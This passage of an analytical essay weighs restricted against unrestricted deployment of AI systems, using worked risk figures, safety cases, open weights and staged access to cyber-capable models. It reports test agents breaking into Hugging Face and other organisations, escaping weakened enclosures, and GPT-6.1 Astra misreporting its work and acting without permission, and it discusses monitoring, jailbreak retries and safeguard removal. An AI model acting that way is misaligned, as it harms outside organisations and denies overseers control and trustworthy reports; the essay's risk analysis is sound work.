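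Withdrawing the system limits how long a fault can cause errors. If the service stops using the system within a week of the fault's first errors, the 500 expected errors fall to 500 ÷ 52, or about 10. The 250 known errors remain, so the total is about 260.

The service should decide in advance what will make it withdraw the AI system. With five million calls a year, known errors happen less than once a day on average, and an active fault would add about 137 a day. A rule to stop after ten serious errors in one day would almost never cause a false alarm. But errors are hard to count promptly, because a caller wrongly told to stay at home may reach hospital three days later, and somebody there has to connect her illness with the advice. Withdrawal also requires enough trained nurses to take over, so a service that has dismissed its nurses can't safely withdraw the system. The service can test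 its plan with a drill that measures how long the nurses take to take over after an error is planted.

### What happens when the limits are combined

The check and the one-week withdrawal together bring the expected total below the nurses' 100:

| Limits | Known errors | Expected hidden-fault errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Check that catches 70% of both kinds | 75 | 150 | 225 |
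| Withdrawal within a week | 250 | 10 | 260 |
| Both | 75 | 3 | 78 |
| Check that catches only known errors | 75 | 500 | 575 |
| The same check, with withdrawal within a week | 75 | 10 | 85 |

The total of 78 depends on the assumption that the check catches errors from hidden faults as often as errors from known ones. This may well be false, because nurses who have never seen the new infection could miss its early symptoms just as the system does.

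If the check catches none of these errors, the total rises only from 78 to 85, provided the service withdraws the system within a week. But the nurses who miss the errors are also the people most likely to report the fault. If nobody else notices it, the service won't stop the system that soon, and the total could approach 575. The service has about 18 days to discover the fault before the expected total passes 100 if the check misses it, and about two months if the check catches 70% of the errors.

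The service therefore needs a second source of alarms that doesn't rely on the nurses' judgement. For example, hospitals could report every patient who had called the line in the previous week and been told to stay at home.

The figure of 78 is an average. If the fault exists and the infection arrives, about 290 serious errors would still get through in one week with both limits in place. Without the check there would be about 960, close to the number that would fill the hospitals in the earlier example. The service has to decide whether it could cope with a week of 290 serious errors, as well as whether the average is low enough.

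### Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies began using staged access for their most capable cybersecurity models in 2026. In early April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations under Project Glasswing. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of these organisations were to use the model for defence, mainly by finding flaws in their own code before attackers did.

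The limit existed because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for a thief. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The early partners would have that long to repair their software.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

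The number of flaws repaired is a better measure of whether the programme lowers risk than the number found, because an unrepaired flaw is still dangerous and may be more so if a list of such flaws leaks. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, rather than finding them.

The restriction also excluded most defenders. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had them. An unprotected hospital outside the programme benefited only if one of its suppliers was in the programme and fixed the software the hospital used.

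On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The safeguards may have been almost ready in June, or Anthropic may have accepted less robust ones than it had described. In staged access, the decision to move to general release most needs published evidence, because the number of possible attackers then rises sharply.

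According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Such an order can work when a model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

By November, Anthropic was offering the same underlying model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. When Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Business customers outside the application programme can also use Mythos through a product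 that scans code and monitors it for flaws, which restricts what the model is used for more than who can use it.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If so, the change helps legitimate users a lot without helping attackers. But blocks would also fall if the safeguards let more attackers through. Telling these cases apart requires sending both versions the same harmful requests and comparing how many each one answers.

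### GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but restricted some of its functions. On 1 September it announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group with full access to the restricted functions included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for approved security users, once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much.

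Everyone else got Astra with stricter safeguards. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days of use can reveal that a safeguard constantly blocks ordinary work, but probably won't reveal a rare fault.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the odds of at least one success in eight attempts would be slightly better than even. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards. Separate programs look for misuse across conversations, and Astra refuses more kinds of request from accounts that seem risky. Other monitors check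 the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop it if it seems to be exceeding its instructions.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated customers and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue is too restrictive. They say it puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. If they are right, a limit meant to reduce attacks could increase them by slowing defenders more than attackers.

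Since October, OpenAI has tightened the public limits and given approved defenders more access. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to a limited number of customers, who faced additional identity checks and closer monitoring. NATO and government cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland are among the defenders with access to OpenAI's cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That page also gives some evidence of benefit. In a review that used models from OpenAI and others to examine 27 software projects, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine.

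GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November with stricter default limits for the public. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges these limits hinder some legitimate research, and that the model is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room to monitor the models' tasks inside the company and stop them if necessary.

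A test in December showed how much capability these limits restrict. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test so far, a simulated company network. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded. The network had no human defenders, who might have stopped the models at a real company. The people who approve access still have to plan for someone getting around the public safeguards and using such a capable model for attacks.

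### When the limits did not hold

The best-known failures of 2026 happened before release, when only the developers had access. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that test versions of their models had accessed other organisations' platforms online (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had relied on the test environment to keep them away from real systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August report and Fortune's coverage. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed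 to be isolated from one another.

A rule to withdraw the system within a week would have made little difference, since the attack was over in three days. A break-in is also easier to notice than bad medical advice, because the victim is looking for intruders. The one-week assumption for the telephone line is therefore optimistic unless the service has a dedicated way to detect the errors.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The limits on the models failed because Anthropic had configured the tests wrongly. If the earliest breach was in April, at least three months passed before the public knew, although Anthropic may have discovered it sooner.

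In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press. The company briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg reports. Complete disconnection is easier to verify than a connection with exceptions, but it presumably makes models harder to train for work that needs the internet.

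Restricting which customers could use the models would have prevented none of these incidents. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) observes that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during safety testing. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, the company had weaker safeguards on its own tests than on its public products. A developer who counts only released products as deployments will leave the risk from testing out of the total.

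OpenAI responded by strengthening its training systems' isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also built tests based on the incident, with tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Anthropic reports a similar improvement across more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened enclosure. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

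These are big improvements in the behaviour that caused the trouble, but they don't show that the next kind of failure will be rare. Astra has broken rules in AISI's simulations, and stated suspicions of being tested were more common from Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than from any other recent Claude model. The companies' changes to networks and permissions are more reassuring, because they don't depend on the model following the rules.

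### Monitoring may get harder

Both the check and the withdrawal rule depend on someone noticing errors. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A modest decline in the share of errors the check catches would reverse the result for the telephone line. If the service withdraws the system within a week, the check has to catch about 62% of errors to keep the expected total at 100. If the check caught 50%, the total would be about 130. The check would have to catch about 66% if the service also took a month to discover the fault, and about 87% if it never withdrew the system. A health service that measured 70% when it bought the system therefore has little room for decline, and has to measure again whenever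 the system or the checker changes.

### When restriction can stand in for insight

Restricting how an AI system is used can reduce the need for an interpretability guarantee by limiting the damage the system can do. If the health service relies on such a restriction, it must be able to say how bad the remaining damage could be and be willing to accept that risk.

Restricting use so that total risk does not rise is realistic for many ordinary uses. A hospital that uses a language model to draft appointment letters can give it no access to medical records, have staff read each letter, and go back to writing the letters itself the same afternoon if needed. It can calculate the harm the model could do in the worst plausible week without knowing how the model works internally. The telephone line is a harder case, but it could qualify if the service starts small, keeps its nurses, and has a way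 to detect problems even when the nurses are wrong.

The limits must also hold if the model behaves badly. Requiring a nurse's approval or withholding network access can meet that condition, but telling the model to stay within its task can't. Monitoring by another AI system falls in between, because the monitor may share the model's blind spots.

Withdrawing a model comes too late to prevent harms that are fast and irreversible. If a model could help someone disable a power grid in an afternoon, stopping it within a week would only prevent later attacks. Limits on the model must therefore prevent such harms before they occur, and the developer needs strong evidence that these limits will hold against both determined attackers and the model itself. After the incidents of 2026, a developer's assurance that its model is contained is not enough. It is safer to withhold the dangerous function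 until outsiders have tried and failed to break the limits, even though some defenders will have to work without it.

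## Judging whether unrestricted use is safe

Restricting what an AI system may do reduces the evidence needed to show that its use is safe. If the health service's telephone system never judges infections, the service doesn't need to know how well it would judge them. Lifting that restriction makes this evidence necessary, as does allowing any other use. A claim that unrestricted use is safe must therefore hold for every user, purpose and connected tool, including those nobody has tested.

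An agent that can use any of 20 tools has more than a million possible combinations of them (2²⁰), far too many to test, and two tools that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent that only reads e-mail can't spend its owner's money, and one that only pays bills its owner types in won't take instructions from a stranger, but an agent that does both may send money to a thief who e-mails it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for the most advanced models, whose abilities depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the other systems they interact with.

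### Why a good average or comparison is not enough

Suppose testers cover 99.9% of what people do with a model and find that it fails seriously once in a million uses. Nobody has tested the other 0.1%. If the failure rate there is r, the overall rate is

0.999 × (1 / 1,000,000) + 0.001 × r

| Failure rate in the untested uses (r) | Serious failures per million uses overall |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 |
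| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 |

When r is 1 in 100, about 90% of failures come from 0.1% of uses. A developer can remove the second term by limiting the model to the tested uses. Without that limit, the developer needs an upper bound on r, which tests on ordinary uses can't provide, however many are run. The 0.1% may also grow, because a thief who finds a failure he can profit from will repeat it and tell others.

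A favourable comparison with an older model doesn't show that unrestricted use of a new one is safe. The new model may be safer for everything people did with the old one and still do harm in ways the old one couldn't, such as deleting the wrong files.

### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case of unrestricted use. Anyone can download the model, change it and run it where its developer can't monitor it. A developer can always publish its weights later, but can't take them back once it has. If the telephone line's supplier had published its system, nobody could have withdrawn every copy when errors appeared, and the supplier could only have asked people to stop using them.

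Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix reaches downloaded copies of a model only if the people running them install it. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights itself.

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but a little further training by someone else can often remove the refusals. Training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Criminals don't need the skill to do this themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model. Testers therefore have to judge the most dangerous version a skilled team could make, and assume that anyone who wants it can get it. Keeping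 dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last better, because nobody can recover knowledge the model never had. But a user can still supply that material in a prompt.

The marginal-risk argument for publishing model weights is that withholding a model doesn't prevent harm if cheap, widely available tools can already do the same things. Publishing may also bring large benefits. Tse and colleagues mention places with unreliable internet, organisations whose data can't leave the building, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect. Some interpretability research also needs direct access to weights, so a ban on publishing them could delay progress in understanding opaque systems.

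The argument that publishing a model adds little risk because equivalents are already available is convincing for a model well below the best ones available, but much less so for a model near the frontier. The new model with its safeguards removed should be compared with what a criminal can actually get today. A commercial model that refuses his requests, and whose provider closes his account, is not equivalent. The comparison also holds only on the day of release, because someone may connect the published model to better tools a year later, when its developer can no longer respond. And since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

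Tse and colleagues accept the marginal-risk argument as a guide to how much testing a release needs, but they would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome defined in advance. For models in between, they recommend staged or controlled access. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then others got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gives people time to find faults, though publishing the weights is still irreversible.

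The framework leaves out the risk of people losing control of a model, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. I doubt this omission is reasonable for capable agents, since a developer can shut down a model on its own servers but can't shut down copies running on other people's.

### How a safety case is built

Someone who thinks a system is safe should be able to explain why in a way that others can challenge. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are unacceptable before judging the argument.

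A hospital that translates its appointment letters with a language model could build this one (with invented figures):

| Part | The hospital's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next three months, fewer than one translated letter in 3,000 will reach a patient with a serious mistake |
| Argument | The model rarely makes serious mistakes, and staff who read the letters catch most of them |
| Evidence | Staff found no serious mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen translations, and caught 27 of 30 mistakes that the hospital planted |
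| Doubts | Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones; the supplier may change the model; the sample contained few letters in Somali |

By the rule of three, the model makes a serious mistake in fewer than one letter in 1,000. If staff catch 90% of these mistakes, fewer than about one letter in 10,000 reaches a patient with a serious mistake. The hospital claims only that the rate is below one in 3,000, because 30 planted mistakes are too few to measure precisely how many the staff catch.

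Safety engineers use the word *defeater* for a doubt that could make the argument fail even if all the evidence is true. The hospital has to answer each one by gathering more evidence, narrowing the claim or stating openly that it accepts the risk. It could check another 300 letters in Somali, or exclude Somali from the claim and keep using an interpreter.

Now suppose the hospital lets anyone use the same model to translate anything. Both halves of the argument for safety then fail, because a sample of appointment letters is no evidence of how well the model translates asylum applications or chainsaw instructions, and no staff member reads the results.

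### What the decision-maker has to understand

A company can have a tidy safety case that nobody there could defend. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is becoming more likely as companies hurry and let AI write the documents. They hold that nobody can make a well-justified decision about whether to deploy one of the most capable models without sufficient understanding.

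Barrett and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the decision-maker can understand, although their requirement sounds like a demand for interpretability. She has to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the consequences of a wrong decision, and why she is making this decision instead of a different one. They would test her by asking her to trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict what would happen if conditions changed, raise serious objections, and describe how the argument would need to change to meet them.

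The person judging whether unrestricted use is safe doesn't have to understand everything herself. She can rely on an expert for a part she can't follow, provided she knows what that part contributes and has good reason to trust the expert. She also lists the things she doesn't understand and checks whether her decision depends on each one. For example, she doesn't need to know how a test works internally if only its result matters. Similarly, a hospital manager using a model to translate letters needs to know whether anyone reads them, but not how the model represents grammar. If her decision depends on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, find someone she has good reason to trust, or decline to decide.

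Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team started from a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims).

That safety case turned out to be of little use to RobotCorp. It covered deployment inside Google, where Google's staff and controls oversee the model, but a customer who buys the model doesn't get those. Barrett and colleagues also defined "severe harm" as more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp could accept no more than $10 million. Barrett's team and later reviewers had also raised doubts that nobody had resolved.

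The team couldn't justify the deployment it was asked to consider. It limited the agent to product developers, added monitoring of the code, and changed the robots so that bad code would do less damage. Even then, it decided only that RobotCorp should invest in better controls and more evidence. Its list of 18 defeaters still included the possibility that the agent would act faster than people could respond, and nobody had worked out where the company's target of one in 10,000 came from.

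Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case showing that a model has sound aims and would therefore do no harm in any setting. If one existed, a customer could rely on it to judge unrestricted use safe.

The trial is modest evidence for the method. Four people worked on it for twelve weeks and designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but they didn't give the tests to anyone. They showed that the method can expose weak reasoning before a deployment, which is useful, but not that it leads to safer deployments. No trial of this kind could show that understanding is necessary, because a decision made without understanding can turn out well by luck. Their claim that understanding is necessary is therefore about what makes a decision justified.

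Barrett and colleagues think the opacity of neural networks can become part of the problem. If a very advanced model might deceive people, a decision-maker may have no way to know whether she understands it well enough. Barrett and colleagues suggest that recognising this would be useful, and I think it would be a good reason to keep the restrictions.

### Arguing for safety before the system is finished

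RobotCorp's team improved its plan by changing the robots, the controls and the decision while it was still building the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, specialists in safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that most safety cases for advanced AI come too late to allow such changes. They trace formal safety cases back to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in that tradition begin the argument when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a finished model.

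Feakins and colleagues compare safety arguments for AI models with those for aircraft engines. An engine is safe because its engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. They say AI developers typically argue that a model is safe because tests at the end of development found no problems. They also criticise a published example that gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

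Littlewood and Strigini found that testing can't replace prior grounds for trust. A record of careful design could supply those grounds, but they would be weaker for a neural network than for an engine. An engineer can calculate how much more force a thicker turbine blade will bear, while a developer who changes the training data often has to train the model to find out the effect. Filtering out dangerous material is a partial exception, because it gives a reason to expect that the model lacks certain knowledge.

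Some AI safety researchers would prefer not to use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing them harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Anyone paid to complete an argument for safety has a motive to stop looking for objections. The York researchers reply that their field has long worried about "paper safety", in which a company uses the document only to justify a decision it has already made. They add that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

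OpenAI has moved the argument back to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. It called full safety cases an aspiration and did not yet propose to require them. It acknowledged that new and complicated behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, which it said slowed its releases.

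Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. The proposal partly meets the York criticism, since a bad result can still change how the company trains the model, but it doesn't make the judge independent. The quality of a safety case depends on the people trying to refute it, and they need the power to stop a run or a release.

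### Four positions on unrestricted use

Amodei's view of very powerful systems leads naturally to the position that they should not be put to unrestricted use until people have insight into how they work. The best argument for this is that an interpretability guarantee would cover untested inputs, which unrestricted use requires. It would also hold for a model that recognises every test. But nobody can supply such a guarantee for a large language model, so the position amounts to a ban on unrestricted use until someone can.

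Other people think evidence of outcomes is sufficient, because the goal is to avoid harm and outcomes show harm whatever its cause, including causes no inspector would have thought of. Even a well-understood machine can injure people. This position is strong where failures happen one at a time and somebody counts them, but weak where the first failure could be a catastrophe, because nobody can wait for that outcome before deciding whether the system is safe.

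A third view, close to Nanda's, is that no method can certify these systems, so developers should combine several and accept the remaining risk. The best argument for this view is that each method catches some of what the others miss, and demanding certainty would rule out nearly every useful technology. But the methods must have different weaknesses. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared weakness defeats all three, about one in 20 gets through, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. Someone also has to say how large the remaining risk is and who agreed to bear it.

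The fourth position is that some risks are too high to take, whatever competitors do and however many other uses go well. The victims of a catastrophe are no better off because another company's model was equally dangerous. The red lines that Tse and colleagues recommend are limits of this sort. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also set one, barring the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But "sufficiently minimized" is not a numerical threshold, and OpenAI's leaders could reject the advice of the internal group that assessed the safeguards.

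An absolute limit defines how much risk is too much. Insight into how a system works, its outcomes, and layers of safeguards are ways of showing that the system stays within that limit, so a person can support the limit and also accept any of these methods.

### What it costs to withhold a system

A limit on risk can also cost lives. Imagine a model that would save 10,000 lives a year through better medical care if everyone could use it, but might cause a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. If the only alternative were to withhold it completely, the expected deaths would balance when the yearly chance of a catastrophe was

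10,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

Below that, withholding the model would on average cause more deaths than it prevented. A supporter of an absolute limit might still withhold it, because a society can recover from 10,000 deaths much more easily than from 100 million.

There is usually another alternative, which is restricted use. Suppose restrictions would preserve 80% of the benefit and remove 90% of the risk. Lifting them would then save 2,000 more lives a year and add nine-tenths of the original chance of a catastrophe. The break-even point is now

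2,000 ÷ (0.9 × 100,000,000) = 1 in 45,000

So someone confident that the chance is 1 in 20,000 should prefer restricted use to unrestricted use, and unrestricted use to no use. People arguing for unrestricted use often count all the model's potential benefits, but they should count only those that restrictions would prevent. These would be large if the restrictions excluded nearly everyone who needed the model. The figures here are invented, and for a real model the chance of a catastrophe would be the hardest number to estimate.

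### A spam filter

A spam filter can only put a message in the inbox or the spam folder. This limit protects people better than most rules about its use could. If the filter misfiles one genuine message in 10,000, someone who receives 50 a day will have about two misfiled in a year and can still find them. A billion such users would have nearly two billion messages misfiled a year, but most of the harms would be trivial and reversible.

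A spam filter may have a hidden fault. After an update, for instance, it might send every message from one hospital to the spam folder. Patients would miss appointments, but the hospital would soon hear about it and the provider could restore the old version. Evidence of outcomes is therefore enough to judge whether unrestricted use is safe, and the filter's risk would stay within any sensible absolute limit. If people had to do without the filter until it came with an interpretability guarantee, they would have to search for real messages among thousands of fraudulent ones.

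Someone could misuse the spam filter by letting it discard messages to an ambulance service. That would be dangerous, but they could make the same mistake with a simple list of banned words. Publishing the filter's weights would be more of a nuisance, because spammers could rewrite their messages until the filter let them through, and the provider would have to train a new one.

Unrestricted use of an ordinary spam filter is therefore defensible. Separate error rates for each language and type of sender are the evidence most likely to be missing, and they matter because the filter may block nearly all of some people's messages.

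### A diagnostic model

The MASAI trial strongly supports using one AI system in breast screening, with radiologists who can overrule it. Unrestricted use would let anybody upload any scan, for any reason, and act on the answer without seeing a doctor.

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be useful for only one of them. Suppose it detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people:

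| | Women invited to screening | Young women with no symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, per 100,000 | 700 | 10 |
| Cancers the model flags | 560 | 8 |
| Healthy women it flags | 1,986 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a flagged woman has cancer | 22% | 0.4% |

Among the young women there are 250 false alarms for every cancer the model finds. Some of the women with false alarms would have needless biopsies, and many would spend weeks in fear. Seeing inside the model wouldn't help, since it has no hidden fault and works exactly as it did for the older women. The model is probably also less accurate on scans unlike those in its trial.

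Somebody who judges models by their outcomes should therefore oppose unrestricted use here, because the outcomes were measured in a much narrower use. Combining methods doesn't supply the missing evidence either, unless one of them is a trial on the new group. London's warning still applies to hospitals that could use the model under the trial's conditions. Refusing it there because it is opaque could lead to deaths, a much greater harm than limiting the model to those conditions would cause.

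That drawback is greater where there are no radiologists. A clinic there might do better with the model than with nothing, and should be able to try it and count the results. But that would be another restricted use. To defend unrestricted use, the developer would need trials with different age groups, on different machines and with people who act on the model's answer alone, as well as a way to find the cancers the model missed. The developer may reasonably prefer to test and approve each use separately.

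### A general-purpose agent with internet access

An agent on the internet can send messages, spend money, run programs and use tools that other people invent after its release. Its developer can't list all the harms it might do, and some users will try to do harm with it.

Most of the evidence is about agents under control. In one experiment, OpenAI gave an agent a small set of tasks on which it had misbehaved during internal use, this time with a new monitor. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging for uses in which OpenAI runs the monitor, but it is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet and no evidence about a downloaded agent without a monitor.

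The argument for combining several methods supports restricted use much better than unrestricted use. OpenAI's protections include isolated computers, limits on access, monitoring and training the model to behave well (alignment). Lifting every restriction would remove most of these protections and leave the model's own behaviour as the main safeguard. In November, OpenAI said that during training "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

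Good behaviour in one version of a model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi. The model also pressed on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these problems by testing, so testing can be enough to reject an agent. It is much harder to justify accepting one for every possible use, especially after the year's incidents, in which agents got past limits that their developers had trusted.

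Present evidence doesn't justify unrestricted use of a highly capable agent. Nobody has an interpretability guarantee for such an agent, or a record of outcomes that could rule out a rare catastrophe. Someone who accepts residual risk would have to estimate it, and someone with an absolute limit would have to know that the agent stays below it. But the marginal-risk argument may be good enough for a weak agent that can book a train ticket but fails at anything more complicated, provided that even a skilled team couldn't make it much more dangerous.

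Developers lack evidence that the capable agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it's being tested, that its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them, or that it stays safe when people connect it to new tools. They could get some of this evidence by attacking their own models and letting outsiders do the same. But unrestricted use would include tools that don't exist yet, so developers would also need a reason to expect good behaviour without testing every tool. An interpretability guarantee would provide such a reason, and nobody has yet found an adequate substitute.
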